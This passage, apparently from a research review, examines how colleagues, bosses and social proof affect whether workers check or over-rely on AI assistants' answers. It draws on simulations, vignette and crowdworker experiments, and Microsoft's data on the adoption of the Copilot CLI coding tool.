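At first only the leader skips the check, which makes m one third and lowers the cutoff from 0.80 to about 0.63. Ben, whose trust is 0.70, then stops checking. Now two thirds of the team accept answers unchecked, the cutoff falls to about 0.47, and Ana, whose trust is only 0.60, stops too. Nobody's trust in the assistant has risen, so a survey of trust would not show the change.

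Biswas got the same results whether the network had hubs or random connections. In this model, unchecked use can spread without a prominent person. A real leader's example may influence people more than a colleague's, but Biswas could not test this because the simulation has no ranks.

### A gradual decline instead of a tipping point

The three-person team goes from mostly checking to never checking in two steps. Biswas's simplified theory, in which every agent responds to the population's average behaviour, also has a tipping point when social proof is strong enough. Near that point, a population could settle into either of two stable states, one with much more checking than the other, depending on where it started.

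In the full simulation, by contrast, checking declined smoothly as social proof grew stronger. Biswas ran it with agents who started with low trust and again with agents who started with high trust, and the two sets of runs matched at every level of social proof. If there had been two stable states, the cautious agents would have kept checking at some levels where the trusting ones had stopped.

*Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (Bouchaud, 2012) explains in general terms when imitation produces sudden jumps. If people are nearly identical, a push just strong enough to move one person moves almost everyone. If their preferences vary widely, or if they choose partly at random, the same push moves only the few who were already close to changing their minds, and jumps require much stronger imitation. The tipping point probably disappears because Biswas's agents accumulate different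 experiences and do not always take the option that looks best.

Imitation can still magnify a small change. In Bouchaud's model, each person who switches leads an average of n others to switch, and each of those leads n more. If n is below 1, each initial switch results in an average of 1/(1 − n) switches, including the first. When one worker stops checking, the total who stop is therefore two on average if n is 0.5, and ten if n is 0.9. If n is above 1, a single switch can spread through the whole population.

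Biswas's simulation has no tipping point, which makes a decline in checking easier to reverse but harder to notice. Weakening the social pull brings checking back along the same path by which it declined. In contrast, restoring the old conditions is not enough for Bouchaud's populations once they pass a tipping point, and they return to their earlier state only after a much larger push in the other direction. But in Biswas's simulation, managers have no sudden drop in checking to alert them to the change.

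### Making checking visible

Biswas compared three remedies in a setting with hard tasks, a poor AI and visible unchecked use.

| Change | Share of tasks verified | Calibration regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Checking made highly visible | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Social proof weakened | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Checking made cheaper | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Making checking highly visible reduced overreliance from 0.49 to zero, because agents who saw others check became more likely to check themselves. When checking was less visible, agents only partly returned to checking. Weakening social proof, so that agents responded less to colleagues' unchecked use, reduced overreliance only to 0.39.

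Lowering the cost of checking led to more checking but did not reduce regret. Biswas attributes this to the social pull, which a lower cost does not remove. In the three-person team, once everyone has stopped checking, even a cost of zero raises the cutoff only to 0.5. All three have more trust than that, so they still don't check. Regret may have risen slightly because skipping a check is a bigger mistake when its cost is close to zero. Still, when Biswas varied many parameters at once in the conditions most prone to overreliance, the cost of checking affected overreliance more than any other parameter.

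Making checks visible relies on imitation, so it changes nothing if nobody in the three-person team checks any more. In Biswas's simulation, the recovery started from the 4% of answers that agents still verified. When a group is stuck in a bad habit, Bouchaud suggests subsidising the better practice in one place, or making it compulsory there, and letting it spread through local contact. A company could require a single team to check its AI answers and show the results to neighbouring teams. The department head could do something similar at her meeting by showing her staff an answer she had checked and the mistake she found in it.

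The model assumes that agents who check an answer learn whether it was right, and that any check others see was really done. These assumptions make visible checking look better than it might be in an office, where workers can miss errors or tick a box marked "checked" without reading the answer.

The AI's quality also stays fixed throughout a run, while real assistants change with each new version. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) models an AI that learns from the whole population, so people and the AI affect what each other learns. If a company's assistant improved, people with a strong habit of checking could keep doing it after it had stopped being useful. With the numbers used earlier, checking every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time earns 0.86 per task, while accepting every answer earns 0.95.

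## An experiment comparing the example of a boss with that of colleagues

Biswas's simulation left open whether people follow a boss's example more readily than a colleague's. Kornowicz and colleagues investigated this by asking people to imagine themselves in a new job. Their experiment built on earlier work on how other people's habits affect the choice between an algorithm and a human.

### Doing what others do

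Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018), in *Why trust an algorithm?*, paid people to solve timed mazes and offered to sell them an algorithm's help. Everyone knew that the help was imperfect, but the experimenters varied what else they told people about it. Telling people that others had used the algorithm affected adoption more than telling them about its accuracy did.

People who bought the help without any information about it put little mental effort into the maze, judging by physiological measurements. Those who had heard about other users stayed more engaged and performed better. Alexander and colleagues suggest that people perform better when they have a reason to monitor the algorithm. Biswas's agents, by contrast, checked less when they saw others accept answers unchecked. The maze solvers had learned only that others used the algorithm, not how carefully they used it.

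Many people show algorithm aversion, which means preferring human judgment to an algorithm that does as well or better. In a chapter of *Three Essays on Norms* written with Suzanne Shu, Bogard (2022) argues that much of this aversion is a dislike of unusual ways of deciding. People expect to regret a bad decision more if it was unusual, because they can easily imagine having done the usual thing instead. For example, if a hitchhiker robs a driver who has never picked one up before, most people expect that driver to feel more regret than one who does it all the time. People who want to avoid regret will therefore avoid algorithms wherever few others use them.

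In the first of five experiments, 1,168 people read about a patient called Smith, whose blood test missed a rare disorder. Some read that doctors nearly always analyse such tests, and others that a computer algorithm does. Smith had chosen either the usual method or the other one. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants expected Smith to feel 1.14 points more regret after choosing the unusual method, and 0.58 points more after choosing the algorithm. They expected the algorithm to lead to 1.72 points more regret than a doctor where doctors were the norm, but 0.55 points less where algorithms were.

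In a second experiment, 548 people were also asked which method they would choose for their own blood test. Among those who had just read about an algorithm's mistake and had a preference, 4% chose the algorithm when doctors were the norm and 44% when algorithms were. Expected regret accounted for only about a sixth of the norm's effect on choice.

In the fifth experiment, 911 participants each saw ten forecasts of how well baseball players would perform, followed by the actual results. The forecasts were identical for everyone, but some participants thought they came from a talent scout and others from an algorithm. Participants then read that professional clubs mostly rely on scouts, or mostly on algorithms, and chose whether a real-money bonus would depend on a scout's or an algorithm's future forecasts. The odds of abandoning the method they had just seen were 6.6 times as high when they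 had read that clubs mostly rely on the other one.

But a norm can also be evidence of quality. If clubs that spend millions on players use algorithms, the algorithms probably forecast well, and a participant who follows the clubs may be thinking about accuracy rather than regret. In the blood-test story, participants knew that the usual method was 99% accurate but had no figure for the alternative, so Smith gave up a known accuracy for an unknown one. Bogard tried to address this problem by asking 390 people what they themselves thought was normal when navigating to an airport. Those who considered Google Maps more normal were more likely to prefer it to a cab driver's advice, but they may also have thought it more accurate.

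### A new consultant and an unhappy client

Bogard did not study how using an algorithm first becomes normal. A company that wants its staff to use AI could ask managers to set an example or wait for enthusiastic colleagues to do so. Kornowicz and colleagues compared the two approaches in an online experiment with British residents. They used a vignette, a short story in which the participant plays a part.

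The participant is a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis for a client. Unsure how to go about it, the employee can ask a senior analyst or use an AI tool such as ChatGPT, and walks around to see how others work. The story then varies in three ways:

- The employee watches either a superior or some colleagues.
- The people the employee watches usually use AI, or usually ask a senior analyst.
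- The employee does the same as they do, or the opposite.

Every version ends badly. The client complains that the report lacks critical insights, and the participant rates how much regret the employee feels by answering five questions on a 5-point scale. Of the 316 people who finished, Kornowicz and colleagues excluded 59 who could not correctly recall the main facts of the story and 12 who had read it implausibly fast. That left 245 people, spread over eight versions. Their average regret was as follows:

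| What the others usually did | What the employee did | Regret after watching colleagues | Regret after watching a superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked an analyst | Asked an analyst | 3.13 | 3.28 |
| Asked an analyst | Used AI | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Used AI | Used AI | 3.82 | 4.01 |
| Used AI | Asked an analyst | 3.10 | 3.42 |

Breaking the norm raised regret by 0.25 points on average, and using AI raised it by 0.89. When the others asked analysts, an employee who used AI felt 1.14 points more regret than one who asked an analyst. When the others used AI, this gap was 0.52 points smaller, at about 0.62. An AI norm therefore removed nearly half of the extra regret, but it did not reverse the gap as it had in Bogard's blood-test experiment.

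The 0.25 and the 0.52 are almost the same result stated in two ways. An employee can break the norm by using AI where others ask an analyst, or by asking an analyst where others use AI. If breaking the norm adds 0.25 points of regret in both cases, switching from an analyst norm to an AI norm lowers the regret of employees who use AI by 0.25 and raises the regret of those who ask an analyst by 0.25, which narrows the gap between them by 0.50. The two figures should therefore not count as separate evidence for the influence of norms.

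The norm affected regret almost only among employees who used AI. They felt about 0.46 points less regret when AI was the norm, while regret among those who asked the analyst differed by only 0.06 points. An office full of AI users may therefore make a newcomer more comfortable using AI without making anyone uneasy about asking a person.

Using AI had about three and a half times as much effect on regret as breaking the norm, whereas in Bogard's blood-test experiment the norm had about twice the effect of the algorithm. Kornowicz and colleagues point out that they used a different regret scale and that medical decisions carry higher stakes. Bogard's participants also knew that the usual method was 99% accurate, while participants in the consulting experiment weren't told how good the AI or the analyst was. Many of them may simply have thought that a senior analyst would write a better report.

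### Why the boss made no clear difference

Kornowicz and colleagues expected more regret when the example came from a superior. Regret was 0.16 points higher in those versions, but if rank had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would still arise about 11% of the time (p = 0.106). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.36, so the true effect could be zero, or larger than the effect of breaking the norm.

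The sample was too small to settle the matter. Kornowicz and colleagues had chosen its size to detect medium-sized effects, or differences of about 0.4 points on this scale. An experiment would need around 700 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.16. The result still makes a very large difference unlikely, since even the top of the interval is less than half the effect of using AI.

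The comparison tests whether people feel more regret after watching a superior than after watching colleagues, whatever they then do. It doesn't also test whether breaking a boss's norm adds more regret than breaking colleagues' norm, as it should if the boss sets a stronger one. In the table's averages, breaking the norm adds about 0.2 points of regret in both cases. But with only 22 to 36 people in each group, the difference between these two increases has a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, which is larger than the effect of breaking the norm itself.

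The experiment compares one boss with several colleagues, so it varies the number of people as well as their rank. If one boss influences a newcomer as much as several colleagues do, the boss may have more influence than any one of them. Kornowicz et al. suspect that the two kinds of example seemed too similar. Of the participants who remained in the analysis, 107 had read about a boss and 138 about colleagues. This imbalance may be due to chance, or participants may have been more likely to forget that they had read about a boss than that they had read about colleagues.

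The superior in the story either uses AI or asks an analyst, but she does not recommend either, and nothing suggests that she would reward or punish the employee for doing the same. Kornowicz and colleagues deliberately left out injunctive norms to compare the descriptive norms alone. The experiment therefore removed much of what distinguishes a boss from a colleague.

Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) reports that Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam found that managers paid smaller bonuses to workers who departed from an AI's recommendation, even when the worker's own decision was better. A worker who expects this treatment has a reason to accept answers she believes are wrong. Her boss's example would then matter mainly as a clue to what the boss will punish, but the consulting story gives readers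 no reason to look for such clues.

### Learning the norm from junior colleagues

Newcomers may even prefer to learn what is normal from people with little power. For *From whom do we learn group norms?*, Dannals, Reit and Miller (2020) ran four laboratory studies and a field survey. People who wanted to know a team's norms preferred to ask its lower-ranking members and gave more weight to what those members did. Participants assumed that lower-ranking people pay more attention to norms. The reasoning, Dannals explains in Waikar (2021), *Want to Learn How Things Really Work at Your New Job?*, is that senior people can get away with ignoring the norms, so they have less need to notice them.

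Kornowicz and colleagues cite this work as evidence that newcomers follow junior colleagues because they see them as similar to themselves, but Dannals and colleagues tested that explanation and found no support for it. The reason matters to a company choosing whom to ask to set an example. Newcomers would learn most from other newcomers if similarity were the reason. But if the reason is attentiveness, even a senior person might look to the most junior member of the team, as some participants did when they imagined themselves in a high-ranking position.

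"Lower-ranking" here means lower in rank among people the newcomer regards as roughly comparable, such as the other analysts, rather than in the whole company. A department head may fall outside that group. Dannals and colleagues studied whom people consult about norms. They did not study whom people believe about the quality of a tool, or test whether junior members know the norms best. A newcomer could sensibly ask a junior analyst whether people here really use the assistant, and ask the department head whether it handles contracts well.

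When a boss and junior staff send conflicting signals, the junior staff may have more influence on habits. Dannals says that lower-ranking people may regard a leader's statements about culture as "cheap talk". If the department head praises the assistant but her junior staff still write every letter themselves, a newcomer may conclude that the praise is insincere.

### Blaming the analyst, the AI or oneself

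After rating the employee's regret, participants explained in their own words what had influenced the decision and how they would justify it to their manager. Kornowicz and colleagues sorted the answers into themes. When the employee had used AI, participants expressed regret more often, and they mentioned that AI was quick and easy or that they had not wanted to bother an expert. When the employee had asked the analyst, participants more often defended the choice on grounds of quality. Blaming the analyst was a recurring theme only when the employee had asked an analyst although everyone else used AI.

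In their justifications to the manager, participants often shifted blame by claiming they had overestimated the analyst or the AI. One wrote of the AI, "I thought it could do the job of a senior analyst", and admitted being wrong. Others pleaded inexperience or said they were still learning.

Kornowicz and colleagues conclude that people blame technology less than other people, so someone who used AI is left with more of the regret. This fits the finding by Nyilasy and colleagues that people took more responsibility for a discriminatory loan decision when their partner was an AI. The evidence from the consulting story is weaker because it rests on how often themes appeared, and there was no test of whether blaming someone else lowered regret. Asking people how they would justify a failure to their manager also invites excuses.

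If workers choose advisers partly for the blame they can absorb, they will sometimes choose the less accurate one. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the analyst 70%. A worker who values having someone to blame as much as 15 points of accuracy will ask the analyst, and the company will get more wrong answers. A boss who says publicly that she will take responsibility for the AI's mistakes could remove that motive, but she might also remove a reason to check its answers. The themes that Kornowicz and colleagues describe mostly concern blaming the adviser the employee consulted, so they are little evidence of whether workers feel protected when they copy their boss.

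### The missing experiment on a leader's confidence

The results cannot show whether a boss's example leads to overreliance or underreliance on AI, because the experiment measured regret in an imagined case rather than reliance on a real tool. Participants read a consulting story in which the choice between the analyst and the AI had already been made. They saw no AI output to accept or reject, and they could not know whether the analyst would have done better. Expected regret may influence what people do, but in Bogard's second experiment it explained only a small part of even a hypothetical choice.

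No published experiment appears to vary how much confidence a leader expresses in an AI tool and then measure how much staff rely on it. The closest is Almog's, in which freelancers accepted fewer AI suggestions when an evaluator could see how often they accepted them. The freelancers made real decisions for real pay, but the experiment varied what the evaluator could see rather than what she thought of the AI.

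Almog's other results suggest that a leader may find it hard to talk workers out of such fears. All the workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge them on how accurate they would be if they repeated the AI-assisted job. Some also learned that the evaluator had heard about their strong record. They still took fewer of the AI's suggestions when she could see them switch. When watched, workers spent about two seconds longer on their first choices without becoming more accurate, and they got no better at judging when to switch.

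The workers' fears had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, and paid them according to how accurately the person they were paired with later performed. This gave them a financial reason to consider only accuracy, yet they marked a worker down slightly more for accepting three extra AI suggestions than for giving one wrong answer. The managers in the bonus study penalised the opposite behaviour, so workers cannot assume that every boss holds the same view of AI use, and a clear statement from their own boss could matter a good deal.

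A company can also endorse an AI system by giving it a certain status. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes an experiment in which managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Some thought an AI tool had produced the documents, and others thought an AI team member called Alex-3 had. Overall, the label made no significant difference. Among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees", however, those who thought they were reviewing Alex-3's work monitored it 16% less closely than those who thought it came from a tool. Unlike regret ratings, this is evidence of how closely people check an AI system's work. But the effect appeared only in a subgroup, and organisations with AI "employees" may differ from others in many ways.

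Other recent experiments examine different links between leaders and staff. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,000 American and British managers to see whether middle managers hold back adoption. It concerns what leaders decide to support, not what their staff do with AI's answers. In *Moving Laggards*, a trial registered for May to October 2026, researchers plan to randomly assign about 10,000 employees of a large European bank to training, e-mail nudges, both or neither. The trial is large enough to detect small effects on adoption, but it does not vary what employees hear from their bosses.

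Some experiments on colleagues' opinions count how often people accept wrong answers, and a company could do the same for leaders. Managers would praise the AI assistant in some teams, explain what it does well and badly in others, and say nothing in the rest. Everyone would then work through the same questions with the assistant's answers, some of which the experimenters knew to be wrong. Comparing how many wrong answers each group accepted, and how many right ones it rejected, would show how the managers' words affected people's judgement. The company would have to assign whole teams at random, since colleagues repeat what their managers tell them. If a respected colleague gave the same speeches in other teams, the experiment could also separate the effect of the speaker's rank from that of the message.

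## Experiments on colleagues' opinions and mistaken reliance on AI

Kornowicz and colleagues measured regret in an imagined job. Other researchers have shown participants real AI answers, some of them wrong, and varied what participants learned about other people's views. These experiments measure overreliance and underreliance separately. None involves a boss, and most of the "colleagues" are strangers recruited online.

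A colleague can offer an opinion on the tool ("the assistant is excellent") or on a particular case ("I think it has the notice period wrong in this contract"). Only an opinion on a particular case can single out a wrong answer.

### What a colleague's disagreement is worth

In a hypothetical example, an AI assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A colleague answers the same questions without seeing the assistant's answers and gets 70 right. Her mistakes are independent of the assistant's.

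| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Chance that the assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague agrees | 56 | 6 | 10% |
| Colleague disagrees | 24 | 14 | 37% |

The chance that an answer is wrong rises from 20% to 37% when the colleague disagrees with it and falls to about 10% when she agrees. Even when she disagrees, the assistant is more likely to be right than she is. Out of 100 answers, she disputes 38, of which 14 are wrong. A worker who rejects all 38 avoids 14 of the 20 errors but also loses the 24 right answers. If he checks them instead, he can find the same 14 errors and keep the right answers.

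General praise for an AI assistant does not help a worker identify which of its answers are wrong. Even a more specific remark, such as that the assistant is bad at contracts, does not show which contract contains the mistake.

### Film reviews with a second opinion

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which crowdworkers decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews, each just under 300 words long, and saw an AI's answer beside each one. The AI, a version of the 2019 language model RoBERTa, gave only a one-word label for each review, and 15 of the labels were correct. Today's assistants write long answers with reasons, which give a colleague much more to comment on.

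To collect second opinions, the researchers had asked 34 other workers to judge the reviews without seeing the AI's answers. They then picked the three workers who agreed with the AI most often, three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants saw only the AI's answer for each review. The others also saw the opinion of a worker from one of these three groups on every review.

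Second opinions reduced overreliance and increased underreliance in all three groups. When the second opinions came from the peers who agreed with the AI most, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by about 6. Accuracy did not change significantly. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the rise in underreliance affected more answers than the larger fall in overreliance. For every 100 reviews, participants avoided about three errors and lost four to five right answers. The same shifts would have made participants more accurate if the AI had been right less than about two thirds of the time.

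In the second experiment, with 516 participants, the researchers told some people that the second opinion came from another worker and others that it came from a second AI. The opinions were the same. The stated source did not significantly affect reliance. Two of the four groups that saw second opinions were less accurate than the group that saw none.

### Why the gains and losses cancelled out

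Participants gave about as much weight to a mistaken objection as to a justified one. The researchers' statistical model implies that a typical participant with no second opinion accepted correct AI answers 87% of the time and wrong ones 79% of the time. When one of the peers who usually agreed with the AI disputed the answer, acceptance fell to 67% for correct answers and 55% for wrong ones. The benefit of second opinions therefore depended on how often the peers objected to wrong answers rather than correct ones.

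| | Peers who agreed with the AI most | Peers who agreed about half the time | Peers who agreed least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers they disputed, out of 15 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| Wrong AI answers they disputed, out of 5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Peers' own accuracy | 72% | 52% | 42% |
| Change in participants' overreliance (standard deviations) | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Change in participants' underreliance (standard deviations) | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.22 |

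Even the best peers disputed more right answers than wrong ones. Only 27% of the objections from peers in the middle column were justified, and since 25% of all the AI's answers were wrong, an objection from them gave almost no information about whether an answer was wrong. The peers who disagreed most reduced overreliance most, but they would have been poor guides to the reviews.

A peer's agreement did not make participants rely on the AI more. When a peer endorsed a wrong AI answer, participants followed that answer somewhat less often than people who saw no second opinion. Lu, Wang and Yin suggest that participants used the overall level of agreement to estimate how accurate the AI was, then relied on it less in all cases. If so, they used the peer's opinions to judge the AI as a whole and lost the information about which answers were wrong.

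The setting encouraged such shortcuts. Participants spent five to eight seconds on a typical review, far too little time to read 300 words. They saw the peer's verdict but no reasons for it. If a colleague instead points to the sentence she thinks the assistant misread, the worker can check it.

### Asking for a second opinion

In the third experiment, 336 people judged the same reviews, but those offered a second opinion saw it only if they clicked a button. Most never did. Among people who could consult the peers who usually agreed with the AI, 31 (34%) asked at least once.

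These 31 people accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for people of similar age, education and background who had no button. Underreliance did not rise significantly and was about 20% in both groups, judging by the reported figures. Accuracy was 73% with the button and 69% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The 44 people who consulted the peers that usually disagreed with the AI also accepted fewer wrong answers, but they rejected more right ones.

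Lu, Wang and Yin think that asking for a second opinion may help because people ask more often when the AI is wrong. The evidence for this is weak, since the 31 people asked about 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. Having reasonably accurate peers to ask probably mattered more. People who ask may also be more careful than others in ways that matching on age and education does not capture.

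Offering the button increased underreliance and did not significantly reduce overreliance, compared with the group without it. These results cover everyone who had the button, including those who never used it. The 31 who consulted the better peers showed no clear rise in underreliance, so much of the rise in their group probably came from people who never used the button. They may have taken the offer of a second opinion as a hint that the AI was unreliable.

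### Talking to peers about an algorithm

Colleagues usually discuss a tool rather than just share their opinions of it. *The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction* (Alsobay, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports a randomised experiment in which people made a series of decisions with an algorithm's advice. The experiment tested two kinds of social information, direct conversations with peers and summaries of peers' decisions. It also varied whether people received feedback on performance and explanations of the algorithm's individual predictions.

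Neither conversations nor summaries changed trust in the algorithm on average, but both changed how much the feedback and explanations affected trust. An average change of zero can hide such effects. For example, if talking to others made people react more strongly to feedback, trust would rise further after a run of successes and fall further after a run of failures, and these differences could cancel out.

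Social information had no detectable effect on how well people used the advice. Alsobay's later doctoral thesis, *Toward an Integrative Study of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), also reports that social information did not make their predictions more accurate. A company that surveyed its staff after a team discussion might therefore find that their trust in the tool had changed, but that they were no better at spotting its mistakes.

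The same thesis describes groups in which each member knew facts that the others needed. When a language model led the discussion, members shared more information but did not make better decisions. Getting colleagues to talk more about an AI's answers may not be enough either, unless someone works out what their comments imply about those answers.

### When colleagues have already seen the AI's answer

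The peers in the film-review experiments judged each review without seeing the AI's answer, whereas colleagues at work have often read the AI's answer just before they are asked for an opinion. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, studied a setting closer to the workplace. Their participants judged whether health headlines were true, a task on which people working alone were right only 50–60% of the time.

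Each participant saw the verdicts of several earlier participants and one supposed expert. Some also saw an AI's verdict, which the earlier participants in their group had seen too. The researchers invented the expert's verdicts and, in the first two experiments, made half of them wrong.

The AI was always right in those two experiments, which had 201 and 208 participants in the main phase. It made participants more accurate, whether the experts had only claimed their expertise or the researchers said they had verified it. The AI helped most when the expert contradicted it.

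The third experiment, with 373 participants in the main phase, used AIs that made mistakes. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chatbot model, which judged about 80% of the headlines correctly. The other was a much simpler statistical classifier, which judged about 55% correctly. The better AI raised participants' accuracy slightly overall, and the worse one did not raise it.

Those averages combine large effects in opposite directions. The better AI raised participants' accuracy by roughly 11 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by roughly 20 when it was wrong. At those rates, an AI has to be right nearly two thirds of the time to improve accuracy overall. Lu, Li and colleagues conclude that people could not tell when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

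The experts did little to correct the AI's mistakes. In the third experiment, participants' odds of being right were about 1.4 times as high when the expert was right as when the expert was wrong, and about five times as high when the AI was right as when it was wrong. Some of that gap may arise because the headlines the AI misjudged were also harder for people. Giving the invented experts little weight did participants little harm, since the experts' verdicts were no better than guesses. But people might give just as little weight to a real doctor who recognised a false claim, even though that doctor would deserve more.

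The AI also influenced participants through their peers. A wrong AI verdict made earlier participants more likely to be wrong, and their mistakes then misled the people after them. Participants seemed partly aware of this. They gave their peers' view about a quarter to a third less weight when most peers agreed with the AI. Giving it somewhat less weight makes sense, because a peer who merely found the AI's verdict plausible adds very little evidence.

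A worker should therefore ask for a colleague's view before showing her the assistant's answer, as with a second medical opinion. If the colleague tends to repeat the assistant's mistakes, she will dispute fewer of its wrong answers, and her agreement will be less reassuring than in the table of 100 questions.

### When all the advisers agree

People find agreement among several advisers persuasive, even when the advisers are AIs. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 348 people made 50 predictions about strangers. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and gave a final answer.

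The AIs were decision trees, simple models that predict by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. Each was right 70% of the time. GPT-4o, a language model, put their reasons into ordinary sentences. The table shows what participants with three AIs did when their own first answer differed from the majority's.

| Prediction | Followed a wrong majority: all three agreed | Followed a wrong majority: one dissented | Rejected a right majority: all three agreed | Rejected a right majority: one dissented |
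|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 10% | 54% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 46% | 69% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 41% | 63% |

When one AI dissented, people gave up their correct first answers about half as often. But they also rejected many more correct answers from the AIs, much as people shown second opinions on film reviews had done. In these cases of initial disagreement, participants' final answers were right 53–57% of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 47–51% when one dissented.

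Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones. But the AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. Some participants said they treated the majority as a vote, while others said they felt they had to go along with it. Giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational style did not change how much people relied on them.

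Advice from three AIs made people more accurate than advice from one in the income and dating tasks, but advice from five brought no further significant gain. When five AIs split three to two, participants were no more accurate after reading the advice than before. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. A near-even split also gives little information about which side is right.

People are especially hard to correct when an adviser confirms their mistake. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on teams that answered questions with help from several AIs. The teams did well overall. The AIs misled them in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right, and the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from the AIs' help. But when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, they misled teams more than 10% of the time. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt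 the correct advice 64.5% of the time.

Teams that were middling at answering questions were the best at judging when to accept the AI's advice. One strong team rejected too much good advice, and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. A department head who knows contracts very well may likewise be a poor judge of when to believe an AI assistant's summary of one.

### What general praise can change

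A general recommendation affects errors by changing how often people accept the tool's answers. In the three sets of tasks that Srinivasan and Thomason studied, people's trust in an AI correlated with how often they switched to its answer, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95. These figures overstate the link for individuals because the researchers grouped decisions by level of trust before calculating them.

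People seem to pay more attention to general claims about a tool than to information about a particular case. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which an AI's stated overall accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected trust considerably, while the AI's stated confidence in each prediction had minimal effect. If that confidence is well founded, it could help people decide which answers to check.

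Encouraging people to rely on an AI can improve their results if they reject too many of its answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that used several kinds of input, such as images and text. The AI was right in 75% of cases. Participants made the correct decision 61.8% of the time when they saw only its overall advice, and 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each kind of input, along with explanations. With this extra information, they were more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was right. Someone who accepted every answer, including all the wrong ones, would have been right 75% of the time.

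Praise could have the same effect as the fuller presentation, in which case it would help or harm depending on the tool's accuracy. Lu and colleagues used their cascade model to simulate people misjudging that accuracy, in groups of 50 where each person's own impression was right 70% of the time. Groups that overrated a weak AI reached the right conclusion less often than they would have without any AI, while groups that underrated a strong AI only missed out on some of its help.

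That loss can be large if the assistant is very good. But a department head who doesn't know how well it reads contracts risks more by praising it than by saying nothing.

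## How an AI coding tool spread among Microsoft's engineers

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied colleagues rather than strangers recruited online. It used Microsoft's records to follow a new AI tool as it spread among the company's software engineers between January and April 2026.

The tool was GitHub Copilot CLI, an AI agent that works from the command line, the text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. An engineer describes a task, and the agent writes code and runs commands partly on its own. Microsoft's engineers had already used other versions of Copilot for years.

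The records show on which days each engineer used the tool, so they are evidence about adoption, not about trust or reliance.

### Who could have tried the tool

Murphy-Hill and colleagues started with all employees with software engineering job titles. They removed those with access to a rival agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, because an engineer who already has one such tool faces a different choice. This excluded two large divisions where Claude Code was widely available, and engineers elsewhere in the company who held or had once held a licence. They also left out anyone who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January.

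Everyone who remained could use Copilot CLI but had not yet used it. Researchers who look for traces of AI in public code have no list of such people, and they may mistake people who hide their AI use for non-users.

The analysis has one entry for each engineer in each week until that engineer first uses the tool. Someone who first opens it in the fourth week contributes three weeks of "no" and one of "yes", then drops out. The model estimates the odds of a first use in a given week:

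log(P / (1 − P)) = week + division + the engineer's own traits + colleagues' recent use

P is the chance that an engineer who has not yet tried the tool does so that week. Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured colleagues' use over the previous 14 days in three ways:

- the share of code-review peers who had used the tool, meaning engineers with whom the person had exchanged at least three code reviews in the 13 weeks before 5 January;
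- the share of users among engineers under the same second-level manager, who is the boss of the person's own boss;
- whether the person's direct manager had used it.

The researchers sorted the two shares into bands, from no users to more than a quarter. The engineer's own traits were career stage, years at Microsoft, how much code the engineer had submitted before January, and how often they had used the older Copilot.

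The week term accounts for anything that affected the whole company at once, such as a holiday or a general announcement, and the division term accounts for lasting differences between divisions. Neither accounts for a campaign that started in one division in March, because the model has no separate term for each division in each week.

### How much likelier a first try became

On all three measures, engineers were more likely to try the tool if their colleagues used it. The increases in odds below compare the highest level of exposure with none. The 5% starting point is hypothetical, and the other percentages are calculated from it.

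| Who had used the tool in the past two weeks | Rise in odds of first use | Chance of first use in a given week | Chance of trying it within 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colleagues | – | 5% | 56% |
| At least a quarter of code-review peers | 54% | 7.5% | 71% |
| The direct manager | 82% | 8.7% | 77% |
| More than a quarter of engineers under the same second-level manager | 216% | 14.3% | 91% |

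A chance of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. An 82% rise multiplies the odds by 1.82, to about 0.096, which is a chance of 8.7%. A 216% rise multiplies the odds by 3.16 but the chance by a little less than three, from 5% to 14.3%. If the starting chance were 50%, the same rise in odds would take it to 76%. The last column assumes that exposure stays the same for 16 weeks, roughly the length of the study.

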